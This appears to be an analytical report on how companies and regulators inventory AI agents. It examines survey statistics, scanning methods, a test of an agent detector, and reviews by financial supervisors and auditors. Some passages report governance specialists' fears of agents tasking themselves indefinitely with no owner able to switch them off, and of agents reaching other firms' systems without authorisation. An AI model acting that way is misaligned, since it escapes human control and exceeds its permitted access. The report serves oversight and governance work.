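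The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was around 37%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The highest rates in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* were 50% to 60%, for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

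British figures for a single sector differ even more, although they don't come from vendors. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. It also cites the rate of about 75% from the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey. Both figures could be right, because the government survey's category includes estate agents and larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

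### Why governance specialists want a list first

Counting the businesses that use AI doesn't show whether they know what they are running. Elsayed and Jones asked about this in ten interviews with governance specialists and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Nearly all said the first requirement was an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one of them said.

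One specialist feared that when a company's agent deals with a supplier's agent, the supplier's agent might in turn reach a fourth or fifth company's systems without authorisation. Somebody could then manipulate an agent deep in the chain without the person who started the task ever seeing it. Others feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no human owner to switch them off, especially agents that can change or delete records. A more mundane complaint was that staff build agents that duplicate existing ones.

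Elsayed and Jones don't measure how often any of these fears comes true. Their April 2026 paper also draws on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, but the results they report concern what would make the executives trust agents. Of those surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, they give only the share who chose "highly critical", which was 40%, so that figure can't be directly compared with the other two.

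Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, a governance software vendor, and credit its experts with contributing to the empirical findings. They recommend that governance platforms generate descriptions of agents automatically, which would benefit Credo AI because it sells such a platform. They don't explain how they chose the ten interviewees, and if some were customers, it isn't surprising that nearly all of them agreed about inventories. Starting with an inventory still makes sense, because nobody can check the permissions of an agent they don't know about.

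### Why the vendors' numbers disagree

Several companies published figures on agents and machine identities in 2026. Jitterbit (2026) and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) each report the company's own survey. The Salesforce results come from a news article, *Salesforce* (Law, 2026). The SAP LeanIX results come from *Building AI Agents got easier; managing them didn’t* (Hay, 2026), a blog post for PubNub, which sells software for managing agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the news site VentureBeat.

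| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce (from Law) | AI agents, and a register for them | IT leaders | Agents the organisation runs | 12 on average |
| Jitterbit | Integration and automation software | 1,501 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Brazil whose businesses already used AI | "Autonomous AI agents" deployed | 28 on average, with 40 expected by the end of the year |
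| SAP LeanIX (from Hay) | Software for mapping a company's IT | Companies; number not given | Companies that have agents or plan to; companies with visibility into agents' performance or conformance | 98%; 17% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Identity security | More than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers | Machine identities per human identity | 109 |
| VentureBeat (from Plumb) | News and research | Engineers, product managers and data executives at 107 enterprises | Share of their "agents" that are complex, multi-step systems | More than half at only 16% of enterprises |

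The ratio of 109 machine identities to every human one doesn't show how many agents companies have, because many machine identities have nothing to do with AI. The human count is also doubtful. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that respondents expected human identities to increase by 56% within a year. Few companies can be planning to hire that fast, so respondents were probably counting accounts rather than people, or guessing.

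Salesforce and Jitterbit both count agents, but Jitterbit's average is more than twice Salesforce's. Jitterbit included only businesses that had started using AI, which would raise its average if Salesforce's sample was broader. A few large users can also raise an average a lot. Law mentions Alcon, an eye-care company that built over 900 agents in under a year. If Salesforce's average of 12 comes from the same 1,050 IT decision-makers as the Deloitte and Salesforce survey that Techzine described, they reported about 12,600 agents in total, and 14 companies like Alcon could account for all of them. A median would show how many agents a typical company has, but the published figure is an average.

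Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. When Okta, which sells identity software, asked executives about autonomous agents for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), it gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples. Many people know these mainly as assistants that draft text or suggest code. Given those examples, 92% of executives reported moderate or widespread use of agents. But at 35% of the enterprises in VentureBeat's survey, no more than a quarter of the systems were complex and multi-step, and most of the others were basic assistants. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority had anything in meaningful production beyond what Forrester calls "agentish" chatbots.

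VentureBeat's standard is strict, though. A single agent that issues refunds might not qualify as complex, but it can still pay out the company's money. The survey shows that people use the word "agent" loosely, but a board can't tell from the results how many of its so-called agents are harmless.

SAP LeanIX's 98% figure includes companies that only plan to deploy agents. Its 17% figure refers to visibility into how agents perform and whether they comply with requirements, and a company could have a perfect list of its agents without monitoring either.

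Sponsors' interests tend to show in the questions they ask and the results they put first. Jitterbit, which sells automation, emphasises that 78% of projects deliver moderate to high value and that only 2.5% of organisations report failure or a negative return. Okta and Palo Alto Networks, which sell controls, emphasise incidents and excessive access. Salesforce benefits from both kinds of result because it sells agents as well as a product that finds them. Law points out that the Salesforce report's conclusions and the company's product plans address the same problem.

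All this helps explain why vendors report adoption rates of around 90% when the Census figure is about 20%. Most US businesses are small and have no IT executive for a vendor to survey. The fairest comparison is with very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where the Census rate was 50% to 60%. The gap is still wide, even though the vendors' figures should be lower, because they ask about agents while the Census counts any use of AI. Some of the gap arose because adoption was rising and the vendors mostly surveyed later. Much of the rest is probably because vendors define terms loosely, count plans as adoption and recruit people who already work with AI.

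### Respondents can't count what they don't know about

The most basic problem is that managers can report only the agents they know about. If an IT manager reports 28 agents, we can't tell what share of the company's agents that is, because the survey doesn't measure the total. A better sample, a clear definition or a thousand more responses would not fix this.

The error can reverse the ranking of companies. Suppose two companies each run 100 agents. One has never searched for them and reports 12. The other has spent six months searching and reports 80. In a survey, the second company would appear to have the bigger problem with uncontrolled agents, although it knows far more about what it runs. Similarly, when Jitterbit's respondents expect to go from 28 agents to 40, some of the increase may be existing agents that somebody will discover in the meantime.

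Staff surveys can find tools the IT department doesn't know about, because employees know which tools they use. But employees can report only what they remember and recognise as AI, so surveys are weakest at finding orphaned accounts and embedded AI services. Finding those requires scanning accounts and devices.

VentureBeat's survey suggests why a manager's count of agents is likely to be low. Of the 107 enterprises surveyed, 85% used at least two platforms for building and coordinating agents, and 64% used three. A manager who takes the total from one platform's dashboard will miss the agents on the others.

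### What surveys can still show

In surveys, many companies admit to gaps in how they manage their agents. In Salesforce's survey, 46% of organisations had no formal governance framework for agents. Hay reports that 48% of companies in SAP LeanIX's survey lacked clearly defined roles for managing them. He also cites an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, in which 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and 11% felt completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment they expected. Such admissions are usually embarrassing, which makes them more credible, although an IT department that wants a larger budget has a reason to make them. None of these figures covers the simpler question of whether a company has a list of its agents and when somebody last checked it.

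Executives and knowledge workers gave conflicting answers in a seven-country survey that Okta commissioned in March 2026. Of the 292 executives, 90% were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools people were using, but 52% of the 492 workers had at some point used an AI tool for work without explicit approval.

Okta concludes that the executives' confidence is misplaced, but the executives and workers could both be right, because a company might see an unapproved tool in its network logs and tolerate it. Okta also doesn't say whether the two groups came from the same companies. It recruited only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so 52% is too high an estimate for all staff. The share varied from 31% in France to 67% in the US, so the overall figure depends on how many people Okta surveyed in each country.

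Executives and workers disagreed more directly about policy, with 65% of executives but only 43% of workers calling the rules on AI "very clear". But clearer rules might not change much, because only 6% of workers who used unapproved tools said they hadn't known they needed approval. Among the same workers, 80% found it easier to use their own accounts, and 57% thought the approval process was too slow or difficult.

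The executives' answers are also hard to reconcile. 95% were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, but only 34% said it always applied the same security controls to agents and bots as to people. Help Net Security reports that, among Palo Alto Networks' respondents, senior executives believed their companies limited access to what each task requires, because they were thinking mainly of employees' accounts. Security practitioners, who also deal with machine identities, disagreed. Most respondents could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access.

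The best evidence that managers miss some of the AI in their companies may come from official US data, which involved no vendor. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Yet the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI employed only 32% of workers. Even if every employee of those firms used it, that would leave 9% of all workers using AI at firms that reported none. This is a rough estimate, because the surveys drew their samples differently and some managers may not regard an employee's chatbot as the firm's own use of AI. The real share is probably higher, because the 9% assumes that everyone at a firm that reported using AI uses it.

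## What direct measurement finds

Managers can report only the agents they know about, but even unknown software leaves traces. It logs in, runs on a machine, sends data over a network and often costs money. A company can count these traces without asking anyone, so they are a natural check on surveys. But the company is then counting accounts, processes, connections and payments rather than agents or decisions.

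The published measurements are limited. Most scans of real companies come from scanner vendors and cover only those vendors' customers. The most carefully described test of an agent detector ran on a single laptop.

### Five places to look

The obvious place to start is the login system's central directory of accounts, which most large companies have. An administrator can export the machine identities in it, along with their permissions. The export includes software that has its own account in the directory, but it doesn't show when an agent is using an employee's login. It also omits accounts that an application creates and checks itself. For instance, a warehouse system may keep its own list of users, including a "reports" account that was never in the directory.

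The second place to look is on devices. Security software on laptops typically lists the installed programs and refreshes the list every few hours. The list misses scripts that run without being installed, and as Canale and Soulis note, it doesn't show whether anyone uses the programs on it. A scanner can also check what is running at a given moment, which catches some scripts, though one written in Python may show up only as "Python".

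Network equipment can match a company's traffic against a catalogue of known online services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and its tool can't discover any outside it. A match shows that a machine contacted a model provider, but an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same provider. The equipment may miss laptops used at home, and a model that runs on the laptop itself sends nothing out. One method that Canale and Soulis cite could identify which agent had produced a recording of encrypted traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 means no misses or false alarms). But such methods need recording equipment on the network and a trained model, and they don't identify the user.

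There is less research on bills from model providers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. It treats unusual bills as a complement to monitoring network traffic, and rates procurement and budget records as easy to monitor but only moderately informative. The paper is about monitoring by outsiders, whereas a company has its own invoices. If each team has its own API key, the bill may also show which team is running something. It won't show free tools, accounts that employees pay for themselves, or AI features included in a software licence. The amount is also a poor guide to how much authority an agent has, since an agent that approves ten large payments may cost less to run than a chatbot that summarises meetings.

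Finally, purchased software often has an administration page that lists its agents and connected applications. Microsoft's page for its office suite now also lists AI agents found on employees' laptops, under the heading "shadow AI". According to Canale and Soulis, this feature is still in preview, recognises only specific named products such as Claude Desktop, and requires two other Microsoft services.

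Suppose the invoice company from the first section looks in all five places. Its script and payment job run on a server. The approval agent runs on the purchasing manager's laptop and calls a model that the company pays for per use.

| Place | Reading feature | Matching script | Approval agent | Payment job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | An account for the accounting package | A service account | The manager's login | A service account |
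| Devices | Nothing, if it runs at the vendor | "Python", while it runs | The agent product, if the scanner knows it | A scheduled task |
| Network | Ordinary traffic to the accounting vendor | Nothing unusual | Traffic to a model provider | Traffic to the bank |
| Model-provider bill | Nothing | Nothing | Usage charges | Nothing |
| Administration pages | A setting, if the vendor shows one | Nothing | The agent, in its own vendor's console | Nothing |

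The agent is the easiest of the four to find, even though the login system shows only its manager. The embedded feature is the hardest, because somebody has to suspect the accounting package before opening its settings. Nothing in the table would show the company that the agent approves invoices of up to £10,000.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify an agent

A home-made agent has no product name for a scanner to recognise, but its behaviour seems distinctive. It typically keeps a connection open to an online service and runs commands between messages. Security products already detect unknown viruses by their behaviour, so they might be able to detect unknown agents the same way.

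Canale and Soulis argue that this fails if the detector looks at nothing else. They divide what an observer can see of a program p into its behaviour, β(p), and its identity, ι(p). Behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes names, publishers and the services it contacts. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Program a is an agent. Every five seconds it contacts a language model and passes a command to the computer's command line.
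2. Program b is a copy of a with one change: it contacts a public index of software packages instead of a model. It is now an ordinary automation.
3. The two programs start the same processes and open the same connections at the same times, so β(a) = β(b), although ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Canale and Soulis call such programs behavioural twins.
4. A detector f that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so f(a) = f(b).
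5. If the answer is "agent", the detector raises a false alarm about b. If the answer is "not an agent", it misses a.

Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, but it matters because many everyday programs on a developer's laptop are close to being twins. Installing a software package, for example, can involve downloading files over an encrypted connection while running commands.

The argument covers only programs that look identical in every feature the detector uses. A real agent may differ from an automation in ways that simple rules miss. For example, a model's answer often arrives as a stream of small pieces, and the agent's next command follows when the stream ends. A detector that measured this timing might well separate the two, and Canale and Soulis accept that their argument does not rule this out.

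Identity alone doesn't distinguish a chat program from an agent, because both may contact the same model, though only the agent acts on the answer. Canale and Soulis therefore combine identity with behavior. Their main rule flags a program that contacts a known model service and has also started a command line.

### A test with twelve artificial agents

They built this rule and several others into Agent Detector, a free, open-source program for Windows, and tested it on the first author's laptop. The test used 12 artificial agents written in three programming languages. Most contacted a real model service every five seconds and sent a harmless command to the command line. These used an invalid key, so no model answered and the agents did no work. One used a stand-in for a model running on the laptop, one controlled a browser, and one connected only now and then.

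Three more programs were AI components that don't count as agents, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools. The remaining nine were harmless. Three were twins of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks such as installing packages or building software, and one was a loop of routine commands that had inherited a setting pointing to a model service.

The test started each program, waited eight seconds, watched it for 24 seconds and then stopped it. Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and two behaviour rules. The narrow rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command line. The broad rule flagged any program that met both conditions. They ran the test five times with an ordinary user's rights and counted a program as flagged if a rule flagged it in most runs.

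| Rule | Agents found (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The list of names could not detect any of the artificial agents, because they have no product names, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins, as the argument implies, and also flagged a package installation. Both missed the agent with the local model and the one that controlled a browser. Outside the test programs, the broad rule flagged a code editor and part of Windows.

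Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. With administrator rights, which let it read more of the machine, it found 11 of the 12.

They had also changed the detector after seeing earlier results. The first version raised a false alarm about the loop with the inherited setting. The next missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with unrelated websites. The final version handles all five cases, but those results show only that the corrections work. The other 16 of the 21 agents and harmless programs are a fairer test.

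The test included too few programs to rank the detectors. Agent Detector's precision, the share of flagged programs that were agents, was 100% (95% confidence interval 74% to 100%), while the narrow rule's was 69% (39% to 91%). The result also depends on the mix of programs, since the behaviour rules would have looked worse in a test with more twins. The failure on twins is more convincing than any of the percentages, because there is reason to expect it on other machines too.

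Three more programs, which didn't count towards the score, tested known weaknesses in Agent Detector. It missed all three: one used a model service that the tool couldn't identify, one had finished before the scan, and one ran in a part of the machine that the scan doesn't reach. No scan of laptops can find agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud, either.

### An hourly scan can miss an agent that is there

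Agent Detector had favorable timing in the test because each scan took place within seconds of an agent starting, whereas in a company it would scan every hour. Canale and Soulis therefore took the agent that connects only now and then, ran it for about seven minutes, and scanned 40 times at random intervals. The agent was connected during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, confidence interval 23% to 54%).

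Repeated scans help if the agent keeps working. If each scan has a 38% chance of finding it, five independent scans would find it about 90% of the time. But if an agent works for only five minutes a day, an hourly scan would run while it was working only about one day in twelve. That scan would still have only a 38% chance of finding it, so the chance of finding it on any given day would be about 3%.

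Agents that stay connected can also be hard to identify. When a provider shares its network addresses with other websites, the detector relies on Windows' temporary record of the names Windows has looked up. Canale and Soulis kept 12 such connections open for six minutes and scanned them every 15 seconds. The detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 checks and never after the first five minutes, although every agent was still connected.

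Continuous recording would catch more short-lived agents but require storing and searching far more data. Canale and Soulis didn't test it. They also didn't measure how common unapproved agents are in any company, and they propose a field study to find out. Until someone does that study, a scan that finds no agents is weak evidence that there are none. Agent Detector's reports list the sources the tool couldn't read, so that an administrator doesn't mistake a gap in the scan for an absence of agents.

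### What vendors found at their customers

Orchid Security sells software that examines how applications handle accounts and logins. Its report *The Identity Gap* (2026) uses data collected between April 2025 and March 2026 from applications at large organisations in North America and Europe. In these applications, 67% of non-human accounts logged in and received their permissions inside the application, without going through a central directory.

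Orchid Security's press release *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* (2026) describes the same accounts as "created directly within the application". Calling them "unseen" goes further than the data, because Orchid observed where the application checks the login, and the people who run that application may know the account well. The figure is a good reason for a company to look inside its applications as well as in its directory, but it doesn't measure how many accounts are missing from every list.

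Orchid also reports that 40% of all accounts were orphaned, but it uses the word differently from this report. It means active accounts whose users it couldn't find in the company's human resources system. These include accounts left over from acquisitions, accounts tied to personal email addresses, and possibly accounts of contractors who still work for the company. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how many service accounts have lost their owner, as the departed analyst's matching script did.

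The press release changes the meaning of some of the report's numbers. The report found readable passwords or keys in 36% of applications, but the press release says 36% "of all credentials" were readable. The report also says 57% of applications weren't directly connected to a central login service. The press release repeats this but adds that "invisible identity" outweighs visible identity by 57% to 43%, which sounds like a count of accounts. Orchid doesn't say how many companies or applications it examined.

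Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2025) gave a lower figure of 44%, but the two figures don't establish a trend because they measure different things. The 44% was the share of applications with at least one login route around the central service. The reported share of applications that store passwords and keys insecurely fell from 48% to 36%, but that definition changed too.

The other widely cited scan, Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), covers developers' machines. Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server (an add-on that connects agents to tools and data) and that 43% used two or more AI coding environments. Snyk says only that such servers "may be" outside the centralized inventory, and it reports no comparison with any company's list.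 Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the scan as finding MCP servers "outside the centralized inventory".

The scan is still useful evidence that these connections are common and varied. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) counts 4,524 different server configurations among fewer than 10,000 developers, so reviewing each one could take a company a lot of work. The sample included early adopters of Snyk's product for securing AI-assisted development, who probably use more AI than most developers.

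Snyk's estimate of how much of their own AI companies can see is the share of AI components that are models, so it doesn't measure what companies know. *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) says that most security programs see only about a third of their organisation's AI. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that Snyk found an average of 0.080 AI models per code repository, and 0.241 AI components of all kinds, including models, MCP servers and datasets. Dividing the first number by the second gives 33%.

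The figure is the share of AI components that are models, so a company that had listed every component would get the same result. The calculation shows that a list of models alone would be badly incomplete, but Snyk didn't check what was on its customers' lists. Canale and Soulis use the claim to argue that companies find few of their unapproved tools and so deliberately retire few of them, which may be true but isn't supported by this figure.

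In the same data, 1,004 of 3,044 customer accounts (33%) had an MCP server or a framework for building agents in their code. This figure counts code rather than running agents, so it may include frameworks that a developer tried once and never used again.

### Measurements from outside the security industry

Two papers on Microsoft's business software come from researchers who don't sell scanning tools. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), by Longo, Verna and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino, covers outside applications that connect to Microsoft 365, the office suite. The researchers gathered data on more than 8,000 applications but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. This was partly because their automatic installer often failed, and partly because Microsoft's stores disclosed permissions inconsistently. Of three ways to install the same Wikipedia add-in,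 only one showed the user any information about its permissions.

The researchers' university, which has more than 35,000 users, supplied a list of connected applications from May 2025. The researchers removed those they couldn't match to a description, leaving 285. The administration page showed what each application could access but not what it was for, so they looked up the descriptions elsewhere. An administrator checking whether a permission makes sense has to look them up too.

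Longo and colleagues then grouped the 1,069 applications by purpose and flagged 139 (13%) whose permissions were unusual for their group. Some could read and change data across a whole organisation for no clear reason, while others lacked permissions they seemed to need. An administrator could check the flagged applications first, though an unusual application isn't necessarily dangerous.

*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked the machine identities in one large organisation's Microsoft cloud for about a year. Around 11,000 held permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared or became active again during the year. A list made on the first day and never updated would have left out almost two-thirds of the identities seen by the end. Most of these may have nothing to do with AI, and this organisation may not be typical, but an annual count would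 have been little use there.

Nearly all the new identities that Parisel could follow for long enough had the same set of permissions as some identity from the original group. Reviewers could therefore assess each set of permissions once and apply the result to every identity that has it, instead of reviewing 31,000 identities one by one.

Reviews would also need to check permissions on more than one date. In Parisel's largest group, of about 1,200 identities, 132 repeatedly cycled through different permissions. A review at a harmless point in the cycle will make the identity look safer than it is. Parisel recommends judging such an identity by the most powerful permissions in its cycle.

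### Access is not the same as a decision

Even a full list of accounts and permissions shows only what software is allowed to do. In Microsoft's system, one permission lets an application read the profile of the person who is signed in, and another lets it read everybody's. Neither permission shows whether the application uses the profiles to print name badges or to choose whom to make redundant.

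*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 real applications built from small cloud programs that run on demand, and found that 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. A company that inferred each program's job from its permissions would therefore overestimate what many of them are meant to do. The unneeded permissions would still matter for security, because an agent might use them by mistake or an attacker might use them on purpose.

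The argument about twins also applies to decisions. Two agents could use the same model, customer-service login and refund system, but one prepares refunds for a clerk to check and the other issues them, because of a single sentence in their instructions. A scan of accounts, laptops or network traffic would show the same thing for both, and so would the bill if they handled similar numbers of complaints.

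The refund system's log could help, because it records whether a refund was only prepared or actually paid, but it won't help if both agents use the clerk's login. To find out who decides, someone has to read the agent's instructions and watch how the clerk works.

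## What auditors and supervisors found when they asked for the list

Unlike survey companies and scanner vendors, financial supervisors and government auditors can require an organisation to hand over its list of AI systems, then compare the list with contracts, internal reports and staff interviews. Supervisors in Australia, Singapore and Switzerland have looked at how banks and other financial firms keep track of AI. In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked lists that agencies must keep by law.

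None of these bodies sells inventory software. Most of them count "use cases", or applications of AI to a particular purpose, such as predicting which borrowers will default. One use case may involve several models or hundreds of agents, and a script without AI isn't counted. So even a complete list of use cases would be only part of a full inventory of agents and automations.

### The first Australian review

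The earliest of the supervisors' reviews is *Beware the gap* (2024), by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. ASIC asked 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list every use of AI that affected consumers directly or indirectly. The firms reported 624 uses that were running or in development in December 2023.

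Some firms needed extra time to collate their answers. The delay made ASIC suspect that a few of them had no inventory or kept their models in several registers, but a firm with a good list might also have needed time to add the details ASIC wanted. There was stronger evidence from one firm, which discovered models missing from its register while preparing its answer. Its policy required staff to enter every model, and it had developed a special system to maintain the register.

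Other firms knew that a model existed but not how it worked. Outside suppliers had developed the models behind 30% of the uses, and at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms. One firm that bought most of its models couldn't name the AI technique behind some of them. It told ASIC that vendors were reluctant to share more than standard marketing literature because of intellectual property concerns.

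A different firm used a model to score borrowers' risk of default, and a bad score could contribute to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after launch, a senior committee received an internal report that the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform and couldn't explain what drove an applicant's score. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. A better inventory wouldn't have solved this problem, because the committee already knew about the model.

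ASIC's findings on how firms used AI were more reassuring, because most of the use was cautious. AI generally helped people make decisions or saved them time, and when it made decisions on its own, it worked within thresholds and rules that people had set. Most uses didn't deal directly with consumers. Generative AI made up only 5% of the uses in operation.

Most firms also told ASIC that they had a "human in the loop" for most of their models. This could mean that a person made each decision with the model's help, reviewed only exceptions, or tested the model from time to time. The software has much more authority in some of these arrangements than in others, so a board learns little from the phrase alone.

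The review is best read as a baseline from before companies used agents widely. Even then, generative AI made up 22% of the AI uses in development, and 14 of the 23 firms planned to increase their use of AI within a year. Thirteen of those 14 firms were planning or had started to improve their governance, but only one appeared to have done so before expanding.

ASIC chose firms it thought were especially likely to use AI, so they don't represent the industry. It also left out back-office functions, so it wouldn't have counted a script that matches invoices. The total of 624 is approximate because some larger firms put several uses on one line and ASIC usually counted lines.

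### What APRA found two years later

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a selection of the largest ones, and published its findings in a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026 (APRA, 2026). All of these firms were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in areas such as loan applications, insurance claims and software development.

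Their boards were enthusiastic about the benefits, but many directors didn't yet have the technical knowledge to challenge management on the risks. APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and didn't look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable behaviour or the effect of a failure on critical operations. A vendor can explain what its product does, but may not know which of the company's decisions depend on the product or which systems staff have connected to it.

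The firms' systems for managing identities and access had not yet adjusted to agents. An agent working under a manager's login would be an example, though APRA doesn't describe individual cases. Staff also used AI tools outside the approved controls. Many firms relied on written policies to prevent this, or detected it afterwards, rather than using technical controls to block it.

APRA also found that AI embedded in purchased software was often opaque. The customer may not be able to see which model the software uses, what data the developer trained it on, or which other companies the supplier depends on. That makes it hard for the customer to test the AI's performance or security for itself.

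The letter pairs its findings with minimum expectations:

| Area | What APRA found | What APRA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Strong interest in benefits, limited technical knowledge, too much reliance on vendors | Enough understanding to set direction and challenge management; a strategy that fits the firm's appetite for risk; monitoring and reporting that cover suppliers, with defined triggers for action |
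| Governance | Few firms had put their AI governance into practice; weak controls over monitoring, changes and retirement | Clear policies and reporting lines; ownership from design to retirement; an inventory of AI tools and uses; human involvement in high-risk decisions; staff training |
| Security | Access systems not adjusted to agents; AI-assisted programming straining the controls on software releases; gaps in security testing | Strong control of privileged access; controls over agents; testing of AI-generated code; prompt security updates; a fallback where AI supports critical operations |
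| Suppliers | Some firms heavily dependent on one provider; few tested plans for replacing it; contracts often silent on audits, model changes and incidents | A maintained map of the full AI supply chain, including suppliers' own suppliers; contracts that allow scrutiny; notice of material changes; realistic plans for replacing critical providers |
| Checking | One-off and sample-based checks; audit and risk teams short of skills, especially for agents | Assessment before launch and throughout use; continuous monitoring in proportion to importance; audit and risk teams that can test AI independently |

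APRA states its expectation about the inventory in a single line. It doesn't specify what each entry should contain, how often a firm should update the list or how it should show that nothing is missing. But asking for both tools and uses is sensible. At the invoice company, a list of tools would include the agent product, and a list of uses would include approving invoices. A director needs both lists to find out which decisions would stop if the product failed. The supply chain map should help with the reading feature in the accounting package.

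APRA treats these expectations as following from its existing standards, which apply to any technology. It warned that it would take stronger supervisory action against firms that failed to manage AI risks adequately and pursue enforcement where appropriate.

The letter's main limitation as evidence is that it contains no numbers. APRA writes of "many" boards and "few" firms without saying how many it examined. We can't calculate how common each weakness was, or measure a trend since ASIC's review, which covered different firms and questions. But the firms APRA examined were some of the largest financial institutions in Australia and presumably had more money and specialist staff than most companies. If their access systems weren't ready for agents, most smaller companies' systems probably weren't either.

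### Banks that already keep lists

Singapore's banks seem to have started from a better position. When the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 for *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), most had a formal AI inventory. Many kept it in dedicated software, while a small number still used spreadsheets, which MAS considered more likely to become outdated.

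The entries generally recorded each system's purpose, the countries and tasks for which the bank had approved it, the other systems it depended on, its risk rating and the people responsible for it. For purchased AI, they might also include the supplier and the version. Recording the approved scope helped banks notice when someone used a system outside it. A model approved in one country, for example, might perform badly in another where customers behave differently.

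One reason for the better lists is that banks had long kept inventories of statistical models, such as those that estimate losses on loans, and could add labels for AI. The department that oversaw those models often decided what counted as AI, and some banks had built tools to help staff classify systems consistently. One bank combined its list of models with its records of data, technology and operations to see how they were connected.

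MAS was looking for good practices to share, so it's not surprising that it found some. Its paper describes what the inventories contained but not how complete they were. The banks were also at an early stage of using generative AI, mostly to support staff. A process designed for models that specialists develop, test and launch may not work as well for an agent that a clerk builds in an afternoon.

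The Swiss supervisor FINMA (2024) published guidance in the same month, based on its ongoing supervision, and its findings were less favorable. Some institutions struggled to ensure that their inventories were complete, according to the law firm Oberson Abels' summary, *FINMA Guidance 08/2024 Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024). Different parts of an institution often developed AI separately, and it was sometimes hard to tell whether purchased software contained AI.

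Some Swiss institutions also defined AI narrowly, which makes an inventory easier to complete but can leave out older software that causes similar harm. FINMA therefore checked whether definitions were broad enough. It also found that some institutions lacked consistent criteria for deciding which applications needed special attention.

The Singaporean banks were trying to find out from their suppliers about AI in the software they bought. Some surveyed suppliers about whether their products used AI. Others were adding contract terms that required suppliers to notify them, or get their agreement, before introducing AI into an existing product. But MAS noted that a supplier may not report changes to its AI that it considers immaterial, even if the bank would disagree.

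### A list that the law requires

An executive order in December 2020 required US federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. Agencies must update their lists at least once a year and publish them, although they can withhold sensitive uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets the detailed rules.

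The first broad audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, with about 200 in operation. Five of the 20 provided comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. The problems included empty fields, duplicates and inaccurate listings, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023). Two agencies listed things they later decided weren't AI.

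GAO judged only the information on uses that agencies had reported, so its results don't show how many agencies had complete inventories. An agency could have missed half of its AI and still be among the five, and a few blank fields may have been enough to put an agency among the 15. When the Department of Homeland Security provided a newer list in response to the audit, GAO found that it still had gaps.

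The lists have since become much longer. At 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The totals fell at the Department of Energy and NASA, but officials there attributed this to a clarification of how the reporting rules defined research and development, so the decrease doesn't mean that either agency was using less AI.

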